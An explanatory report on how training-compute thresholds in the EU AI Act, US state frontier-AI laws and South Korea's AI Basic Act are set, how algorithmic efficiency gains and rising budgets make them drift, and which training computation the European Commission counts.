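# How AI regulatory thresholds based on training compute are kept up to date

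## What a compute threshold is and which laws use one

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or an official guideline, above which an AI model or its developer comes under legal duties. It counts the computation a developer uses to train a model, which involves running a very large body of text, images or other data through the model and adjusting it to improve its outputs. The European Union, South Korea and three US states have adopted compute thresholds to identify general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and especially the most powerful ones. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first threshold, but President Trump revoked the order on entering office. All the thresholds adopted since are fixed numbers, while the methods, chips and budgets behind AI training change from month to month, so each of these jurisdictions has to keep its number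 current.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers rate the speed of chips in a similar unit, FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a law firm's summary, confuses the two units when it gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", though the threshold is a cumulative total.

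Two quantities largely determine that total. One is the number of parameters, N: the adjustable values inside the model that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, D: the pieces of text, each a short word or part of a longer one, that the model processes during training. For an ordinary language model the usual estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP. The 6 comes from counting steps. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards from the error in the model's prediction to find how each parameter should change. That backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, so it adds 4. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms, and for designs that use only part of their parameters on any one token, N should cover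 only the part in use.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (N) on 15 trillion tokens of text (D) takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and roughly a third of the 10^26 threshold that the US states use. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defence of such thresholds, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip that performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, ten thousand chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 operations. A real training run would take longer because chips don't sustain their rated speed throughout training.

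Neither method is exact, but Heim and Koessler don't see this as a serious problem. The largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, so a 20 per cent error equals less than two months of growth. A bigger source of disagreement is which activities to count in the total, and the laws have their own rules on this.

### Why lawmakers chose it

A developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because a run on tens of thousands of chips needs a budget and a plan that specifies the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). No one can test a model's abilities before the model exists. If a legislature wants some duties to apply during training, such as guarding the parameters against theft, it needs a trigger that the developer can work out in advance, and few measures meet that requirement.

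Computation on this scale is also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. These figures are low because they assume an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an NVIDIA H100, the A100's successor, and leave out salaries and earlier experiments. Even at these prices, a university group would not cross such a threshold by accident. A developer also can't easily evade the threshold, because with given methods, using less computation produces a weaker model. By contrast, a developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular test. Outsiders can also check how much computation was used, because the companies that rent out chips can see a customer's usage without seeing the model's design.

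Compute thresholds depend on a link between training compute and what models can do. The evidence for this link comes from scaling laws, the observed regularities by which a model's prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as training compute grows. Practical ability does not always improve as smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think that such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, but according to the article this is often the right way to score, because a sum is either correct or it isn't. Under either interpretation, the jumps give regulators a good reason to look hard at very large models, whose abilities nobody can fully predict, but they also mean that regulators cannot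 infer a level of danger from the amount of compute.

The European Commission chose training compute as a criterion because it was not feasible to list every ability that makes a model general-purpose, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy and says that its approach may change.

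### The first-filter argument

Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because three loose correlations connect the two: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. On some tasks, for example, models have got worse with scale before they got better. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, and how well institutions cope with an attack.

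Heim and Koessler conclude that legislators should keep the compute threshold but limit the duties it triggers. A measure that is easy to take is usually only loosely related to risk, so it should trigger duties that are fairly inexpensive and easy to lift: notifying the regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks. The test results, which cost more to obtain but are a better guide to danger, should then determine which expensive safeguards the developer must adopt. Security precautions can start at the compute threshold, provided that a developer may drop them if its model turns out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler find the same two-step design in older law. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

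Hooker, the main critic Heim and Koessler answer, questioned in 2024 whether compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept much of this and cite her on how crude a proxy compute is, but they argue that she misjudges what a threshold is for.

That reply works for models above the threshold. If a harmless model crosses it, the second step corrects the mistake after some testing and paperwork. But a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second step, because no one has to test it. A first filter should therefore err towards catching too many models rather than too few. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought it could fail altogether if the main training run came to matter less to a model's final capabilities.

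### The lines that legislators have adopted

The EU has two thresholds. The lower one, 10^23, comes from the Commission's guidelines and helps providers judge whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large training set (about 17 trillion tokens, by the formula above). The guidelines do not bind providers, and the number is only indicative, so an exceptionally versatile model is general-purpose even if it falls below 10^23. A model for transcribing speech is not general-purpose, even at 10^24.

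The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. A provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission may also designate models below the threshold. The Commission's powers to enforce all these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to its web notice *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

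California, New York and Illinois define a "frontier model" in almost the same words, as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one with broad training data and many possible uses. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) used this definition first. It also appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* treats the three as a single technical standard.

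In all three states, exceeding the compute threshold alone triggers only the lighter duties, mainly publishing a basic report on each new model and reporting serious incidents. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model using more than 10^26 operations and not have to publish a safety framework.

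South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as at least 10^26 FLOP, citing the legislative notice that the science ministry issued for the decree. A model must also meet other criteria, including state-of-the-art technology, according to ZwillGen. The law firm Baker Botts likewise found that the draft safety notice paired compute with risk-based criteria. In *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, Asia News Network expected the rules to apply to very few models.

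| Line | Date set | Who comes under it | Main duty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, more than 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | 18 July 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content | European Commission |
| EU, more than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | 13 June 2024, in force 1 August 2024 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Heim and Koessler |
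| California, more than 10^26 operations | 29 September 2025 | Frontier developers; more for large ones | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | State of California |
| New York, more than 10^26 operations | RAISE Act signed 19 December 2025, amendment 27 March 2026 | As in California | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | New York State Senate |
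| Illinois, more than 10^26 operations | 2026 | As in California | As in New York, with a yearly independent audit of large developers | Illinois General Assembly |
| South Korea, at least 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria | Decree in force 22 January 2026 | Operators of "high-performance AI" | Manage risks and protect users over the system's life cycle | Cooley |

Not all of these duties apply yet. New York's begin on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. In the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, the safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the audit the main difference between Illinois and the other two states.

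The state laws fit the first-filter argument well, since they mostly require disclosure. The EU's higher threshold goes further because it requires providers to reduce risks as well as study them. Heim and Koessler thought this acceptable if the codes of practice under the Act used test results to determine which measures a provider needs.

### Under-inclusion and over-inclusion

A fixed compute threshold can be under-inclusive, missing models the rule was meant to cover, or over-inclusive, covering models it was not meant to cover. A badly chosen threshold can have either problem from the start, and a well-chosen one develops both over time.

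Under-inclusion grows because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same training computation. They improve algorithms, train small models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation), and use more computation when the model runs. A model below the threshold can then do what only models above it could do when the law was passed. Legislators can correct for this by lowering the threshold.

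A fixed threshold becomes more over-inclusive as computation gets cheaper and budgets grow. According to figures Heim and Koessler cite, the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. In mid-2024 they placed the leading models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold then covered a handful of models, including GPT-4 by outside estimates, and no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. If training computation grows fourfold a year, the leading runs become ten times larger in about twenty months. A threshold set just above the frontier would therefore be at the frontier's lower edge within two years, and smaller firms would then start to cross it unless the threshold were raised.

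A hypothetical example shows how much the two remedies can differ. Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at 10^26 operations because models trained with that much compute can help with a certain kind of cyberattack, and because only the leading firms can afford to train them. Two years later, better methods produce the same ability with a quarter of the compute. To keep covering models with that ability, the legislature has to lower the threshold to 2.5 × 10^25. But training runs have grown sixteenfold over the same two years, so to keep the law limited to the leading firms, it has to raise the threshold to 1.6 × 10^27, which is 64 times the lower figure.

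Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but a lower threshold also covers start-ups and academics who can't easily carry the duties. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve. It can stay put or rise if society gets better at withstanding attacks, or if closer study shows that models of a certain size are harmless. Cheaper chips don't make a model of a given size safer, so a regulator that raises the threshold only to spare new entrants the burden accepts more risk.

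Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose, which the laws don't make clear. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as aiming at a moving target, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. On that reading, the EU's threshold should rise as the frontier advances. California's legislature had two aims that conflict on this point. It defined catastrophic risk in fixed terms, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so the threshold should fall as methods improve. But its findings also set out the aim of tracking the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which would mean raising the threshold. A few sentences later, the legislature acknowledged that models from those smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new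 legislation might then be necessary.

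## Measuring how far a fixed threshold has drifted

To find out how far a fixed threshold has drifted, a regulator needs to measure how much less compute developers now need to reach the ability that lawmakers had in mind, and count the models above the threshold. Researchers have tried to measure both, but their estimates are uncertain enough to change what a legislature should do.

### The drift formula

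Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of training compute yields. Suppose it improves g-fold a year. An ability that took C0 operations in the year of the law then takes, t years later,

C(t) = C0 / g^t

The figure for the EU's threshold of 10^25 after three years is 10^25 / 27, or 3.7 × 10^23, if the gain is 3× a year. It is 4.6 × 10^22 at 6× a year and 2.4 × 10^21 at 16×. All three rates are published estimates, as is the 60× in the last row below.

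| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after 1 year | Compute needed after 3 years | Time until 10^23 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1.7 years |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 1.1 years |

The last column uses 10^23 because that is the EU's lower threshold. If efficiency rises 6× a year, by early 2027 a model trained with less than 10^23 operations could match one trained with 10^25 in June 2024, when the EU adopted the higher threshold.

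Effective compute uses the same formula in reverse, multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained since a reference year, or C × g^t. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^24 operations three years after the reference year. If efficiency grows 3× a year, the model's effective compute is 5.4 × 10^25, more than five times a threshold of 10^25, even though its actual compute is below that threshold. A threshold written in effective compute would keep up with better methods automatically, but only if someone could give an authoritative value for g. Scher points out in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) that this is hard because the quantity is partly hypothetical. It depends on how good a model would have been if someone had used the old methods at today's scale, and nobody did. Researchers usually estimate this by training a family of small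 models with the old methods and extrapolating.

### Where the estimates come from

The estimate of 3× a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They concluded that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient in that period. Over ten or eleven years, that is a gain of 2.5 to 2.7 times a year, which people usually round up to three. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that turn the model into an assistant or teach it to reason at length.

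The 22,000 figure is uncertain even as an estimate of past progress. Developers built bigger models in the same years that they found better methods, so it is hard to determine statistically how much of the improvement came from each. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the figure by about a factor of ten, which would lower the yearly gain to about 2×.

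*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate, about 6× a year. Ho and Denain work at Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models and their training compute. Any one test is useful for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 per cent. To track progress for longer, the paper uses 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each test a difficulty. A model's predicted score on a test rises with its capability along an S-shaped curve, reaching 50 per cent where capability equals difficulty. Two models that have no test in common can still be compared through a chain of other models whose tests overlap.

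To get from capability to efficiency, Ho and colleagues assume that a model's capability depends on its training compute F like this:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and the term b measures the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The public data included only three such families: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168. This value was used to calculate b for every other model, and among the models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

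This result is based on twelve models from a single company, and the estimates vary by model family: 5× a year for Llama, 4× for Llama 2 and 20× for Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1× (no progress) to 50×. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 estimate was so much higher; they distrusted it but had no strong reason to drop it. When they instead used the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not those were the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9×.

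Their scale also shows how much more capable a model just under an unchanged threshold could become, which may be more useful to a legislator than the compute figures. With training compute held constant, better methods add about 0.3 units of capability a year, although the uncertainty in k allows anything from 0.1 to 0.5. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 and GPT-5 in its strongest setting scores 2.65, so three years of progress at the central rate would cover most of the 1.05-unit gap between them. The actual frontier moved faster, at 0.55 units a year, because developers were also using more compute. Fourfold growth in compute adds about 0.23 units by the same formula, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

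### Catching up with an old frontier

Scher used a more direct method. He works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. He chose several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common tests. For each score, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line through those models. The slope of the line is the rate at which the compute needed to reach that score fell. He covered 2023 to 2025 and included post-training compute.

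The median slope was 16× a year, which means the necessary compute halved every 2.9 months. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted was 57×, which he rounds to 60×, or a halving every two months. The slopes ranged from 2× a year at one score to about 30,000× at another, and an early version of the analysis produced 200× because a few models had faulty compute figures. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

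He checked the result on two models from the Qwen series. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall by a factor of about 40 a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and although it is smaller, it uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run. Some of the apparent gain in training efficiency therefore comes from shifting computation from training to use.

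In the discussion under Scher's post, one critic thought that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had created the trend, because a model that used too much compute makes its successors look efficient. Scher reran the analysis without them and got estimates of 44× and 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Three other objections stood: developers tune newer models to the popular tests, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models break the old link between training compute and cost. All three inflate the rate, but the critic still agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress. Their forecasts were also closer than the argument suggested. For the compute needed to match one particular DeepSeek model a year later, Scher's central guess implied a 20-fold fall and the critic's a 13-fold fall.

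Ho and colleagues had tried a similar method in an appendix and found a median of about 10× a year, with individual results from 2× to 400×. They considered it less reliable than their main approach because they had little data for it. Scher answers that his method uses many more models than the twelve Llama models behind theirs. That is a fair point, but more data points do not help much when a few record holders at each level determine the slope.

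The two also treat distillation differently. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because they wanted to measure how much capability comes from the compute used in the final training run. Scher included them because developers will use existing models to train new ones. Scher's choice is right for a regulator who wants to know whether models trained with less compute than the threshold can now have a dangerous ability, because a distilled model can do harm like any other.

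This is mainly a difference in what the researchers want to measure. Pilz, Heim and Brown separate two effects of better methods. More developers can reach an existing level of ability because it costs less, and the developers with the largest budgets build better models than anyone had before. Scher measures the first effect and calls it catch-up. Developers who are catching up can generate training data with the leader's model and already know that the goal is attainable, advantages that developers at the frontier lack. Progress at the frontier may be slower, and measuring it requires guessing what old methods would have achieved with new budgets.

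Updating a law aimed at a fixed level of harm requires the catch-up rate, while updating one meant to track the most advanced models depends more on how fast the largest training runs grow. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) applies the full published range of 3× to 60× a year to a stricter regime, in which states would prohibit training above a threshold. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, warns that the compute needed may eventually fall to what a small unmonitored cluster can supply, at which point lowering the threshold would no longer help.

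None of these rates can safely be compounded for long. At 60× a year for three years, the formula gives 4.6 × 10^19 operations, which a single A100 chip performs in under two days at its rated speed. Nobody has trained a model comparable to a 2024 frontier model with so little compute. If the compute needed for an ability falls quickly over a year or two from an inefficient starting point, that is weak evidence of how much further it can fall.

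### Gains that depend on scale

The formula also assumes that better methods help equally at every size. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by trying to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. They took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements were worth less than 2× each, and their benefits overlapped, so the measured combined gain was 7.9× rather than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with other improvements from the literature added, they could explain a gain of less than 100× at small scale.

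Most of the missing gain came from two changes whose value grows with compute. The first was the move from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly loose error target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, the transformer's advantage is in the hundreds. The second was a correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more data, which gave a further 3.7× gain. In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360×, and these two changes made up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

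This matters for a threshold because compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1× a year over the same period. If a method yields larger efficiency gains at larger scale, and the scale rises every year, then a chart of efficiency over time will show steady progress even in years with no new methods. A regulator is concerned with a fixed level of ability, the level that 10^25 operations produced in 2024, and should measure the efficiency gain at that scale. Applying the rate from an ever-growing frontier would exaggerate how far the threshold has drifted.

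The MIT result does not refute Scher's. It concerns pre-training up to 2023, and the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so its figures for frontier models are extrapolated from far smaller ones. Scher's data come from later models and include the post-training methods that have changed most. No one yet knows how strongly the effect applies near the legal thresholds. Ho and colleagues note that compute requirements might be falling faster at 10^25 than at 10^21, but they did not have enough data to find out.

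The estimates run from 2× to 60× a year, but they all point in the same direction. For models since 2023, 3× is probably too low for catch-up because it leaves out post-training and distillation, while 60× depends on a few very steep lines. A range of 6× to 16× seems the most defensible for the past few years, but over three years even that produces a 19-fold difference in where the threshold should be. The evidence is good enough to show a legislature that its threshold is out of date, but too weak to set a new one by formula alone.

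### Counting the models above the line

If the largest training runs grow r-fold a year, a threshold that starts at C0 must rise to C0 × r^t after t years to keep its place relative to them. At 4.1× a year, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to rise to 6.9 × 10^26 after three years. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls sixfold a year, a threshold meant to track that ability would instead have to fall to 4.6 × 10^22 over the same period. The first figure is about 15,000 times the second.

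The growth rate of training compute has been steadier than the efficiency rate, but it may not continue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts the doubling time for frontier training compute at about six months, or fourfold growth a year. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of new chips for a while if developers use a larger share of their machines for each training run or let runs last longer. If its growth eventually slows to the same 2.5× a year, a tenfold increase will take 30 months instead of 20, and smaller firms will reach the threshold later than the fourfold trend suggests.

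Over-inclusion, though, depends on how many models have crossed the threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, the handful of models above 10^25 in mid-2024 had grown to more than 30 publicly announced models by June 2025. In a 2025 forecast, Kumar and Manning gave 90 per cent ranges of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. They also expected each year to add more models than the last, since developers that reach a given scale tend to stay there and release more models.

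Mondaq's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes an analysis that projects around 30 models will exceed the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. At that rate, the number would nearly double every year and would be in the middle of Kumar and Manning's range at the end of 2028. A legal briefing on the Illinois law, which Mondaq carried after the governor signed the law in July 2026, repeats both figures and adds that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today. Both statements could be true only if the number rose several-fold in six months. More likely, the projection was too high or the briefing undercounted the models.

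Published counts differ partly because few developers disclose their training compute. Outsiders estimate it from the size of a model and its data, or from the chips they think the developer used, and must decide how uncertain an estimate they will accept. In Scher's data, 61 models above his lowest capability level have compute estimates that Epoch rates as confident. The count rises to 80 when estimates rated likely are included, and to 89 with every estimate. These are not counts of models above a legal threshold, but the figures show that about a third of the total depends on the standard of evidence. Good estimates are often missing for the proprietary models that regulators care about most.

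Counts also differ in what they treat as one model. A developer may release a base model, a chat version, a reasoning version and several updates, all built on one large training run. Counting releases would then give several models above the threshold, while counting training runs would give one. Some lists cover only notable models, and some leave out models the developer has withdrawn. A regulator planning its workload mostly needs to know how many developers it will supervise and how many separate reports they will file, which a raw model count does not show.

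### Models that test the arithmetic

The best-known early case of under-inclusion is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula 6 × N × D gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Epoch estimates that a later version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, used 3.8 × 10^24. That version scored 65.9 on the index that Scher used, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024 and trained with well over 10^25 operations, scored below 30. Some of that gap reflects tuning to the tests and longer reasoning, but within fourteen months a model below the threshold for automatic regulation had clearly overtaken one above it.

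Llama 3.1-405B also shows how such comparisons can mislead. It was the first model in the main data set to reach a score of 25, and a year later EXAONE 4.0 reached the same score with just 1.2 billion parameters. The compute needed for that score fell by a factor of 210 a year. Even the critic who debated the result with Scher could not explain EXAONE's performance. A regulator who saw a number like that should test the small model on the specific dangers the law covers before concluding that the ability itself now requires so little compute.

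GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, contrary to the assumption that each flagship model takes more than the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI had found that further post-training gave better returns than a bigger pre-training run. Most earlier models had used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, until new techniques for reasoning models in late 2024 made more post-training worthwhile. OpenAI could not quickly scale post-training up to the size of GPT-4.5, and combining it with an equally large pre-trained model would have taken too much time and too much compute for experiments. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary.

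Training compute was a poor guide to the difference in capability between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 in its strongest setting scores 2.65. That increase is as large as a normal year of frontier progress, but GPT-5 used less training compute. Even if the two models had used equal amounts, the average k would imply a 28-fold efficiency gain in about six months. Training methods are unlikely to have improved that much in half a year. GPT-5 also does more reasoning when it runs, and a formula that includes only training compute attributes the benefit of that reasoning to efficiency.

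Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a more recent case and harder to assess. Co-founder Sam McCandlish stated in December 2026 that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 operations, but he gave no totals or counting method. If he is right under the state laws' counting rule, most of a leading developer's new models that year are not frontier models in California, New York or Illinois. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because a single model above the threshold is enough, but the duties that attach to each new frontier model would not apply to the models below it.

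Outside estimates suggest that at least one model is much larger. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an independent analysis of Claude Mythos, speculates that training it took around 10^27 operations. The figure is based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute and happens to match the long-run trend for the largest training runs. It is weak evidence, because the same analysis found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. It also doesn't contradict McCandlish, who spoke only of most models. Without compute totals for the other models, nobody outside the company can tell whether they fell just short of 10^26 or far below it, or whether they would cross it if the count included every stage of training and the generation of synthetic data. McCandlish's statement is consistent with a model at 9 × 10^25 or one at 10^25, which call for different corrections to the threshold.

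### What a regulator would need to know

Regulators mostly have to rely on the compute figures that developers report. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK, whose evaluations are voluntary, have all done so, and that none has set up an independent technical check that the figures are correct and cover every relevant run. Cloud companies' billing records could already help, but each company's records cover only its own customers, and a developer that owns its data centres has no such bills. Counters built into the chips and secure enough for a regulator to trust do not yet exist; one estimate that Ansari cites allows up to four years to develop them and four more to deploy them widely.

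*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of bookkeeping that needs less new hardware. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check a sample of the entries, for instance by rerunning part of a job. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a large training run. Scher and Thiergart designed this for rival states that expect each other to cheat. A domestic regulator could ask for much less: a total for each model, broken down by stage, with the counting rule and the margin of error stated. Those details would have settled most of the questions about McCandlish's figure.

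To measure efficiency, a regulator needs more than compute totals. It would want old and new models tested on the abilities the law is concerned with, using the same tests and the same allowance for reasoning at the time of use. General indices lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and an average score can rise while the ability to help with an attack stays flat, or the reverse. Epoch AI has begun to publish a separate index for cyber capability. On that index, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was six to seven months behind closed models in October 2026. This lag shows how quickly an ability spreads, but it does not show where a compute threshold should be unless the training compute of both models is also known.

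Developers have the models that researchers still need to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Before a large run, developers usually train a family of smaller models by the same recipe to predict how the large one will turn out. The public has three such families from Meta. Companies can choose to share such material with outsiders. In 2026, for example, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, test scores for unreleased models and internal estimates of progress. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If that holds across the industry, a value of g from 2025 is already out of date. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for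 others to check.

To anticipate under-inclusion, a regulator needs more than better disclosure by the largest developers. It also has to collect compute figures and test results from developers that the law does not yet cover, or buy access to their models and run the tests itself.

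## Deciding which training computation counts

To report its training compute, a developer has to decide which operations to count, and that decision alone can move a model across a threshold. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations. It spends another 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts problems and the training program reinforces whatever led to good answers. It also spends 10^25 running an older model to write extra training text (synthetic data). Pre-training and reinforcement learning together total 9.5 × 10^25, which is below the US states' threshold of 10^26. Including the synthetic data raises the total to 1.05 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model.

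The choice of which computation to count matters more as developers move more computation into post-training, which was once a tiny share of the total.

### What the European Commission includes

The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The rule comes from a recital, or explanatory passage, of the AI Act that mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Methods change too quickly for a complete list, so the July 2025 guidelines add examples of what to include and leave out.

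Any computation that directly updates the model's parameters counts, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the update steps of reinforcement learning. Before each reinforcement learning update, the model generates answers, often many for one problem, without changing its parameters. Under the general rule, the computation used to generate these answers should also count, because the model could not have learned without it. Training a separate model to score the answers does not count.

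A provider counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, including samples it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The Commission excludes synthetic data that anyone can obtain, because it may look like any other public text. A model with 400 billion parameters that generates 10 trillion tokens, at 2 operations per parameter per token, uses 8 × 10^24 operations. A new model trained on that data would therefore reach 80% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 before its training started. The provider could remove this whole amount from its total by publishing the data, but its competitors could then use the data too.

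The Commission excludes failed experiments and evaluations from the count. It also excludes computation that helps only through the lessons people learn from it, so a developer that makes fifty trial runs to find a good recipe counts none of them. A developer that keeps even a tenth of a batch of synthetic data counts all the computation used to generate the batch, but it counts none if it abandons the whole batch after a failed experiment.

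Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation. The Commission counts the training compute of a merged model as the sum of the compute used to train every model that went into it. Merging three models trained with 4 × 10^24 operations each therefore gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If all three were built from the same base model, it would make sense to count the shared pre-training only once, but the guidelines don't specify this.

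When a model is trained by distillation, the provider counts the computation that the stronger model, or teacher, used to generate the training data, but not the computation used to train the teacher. If a model instead inherits another model's parameters, the provider also counts the computation used to train those parameters.

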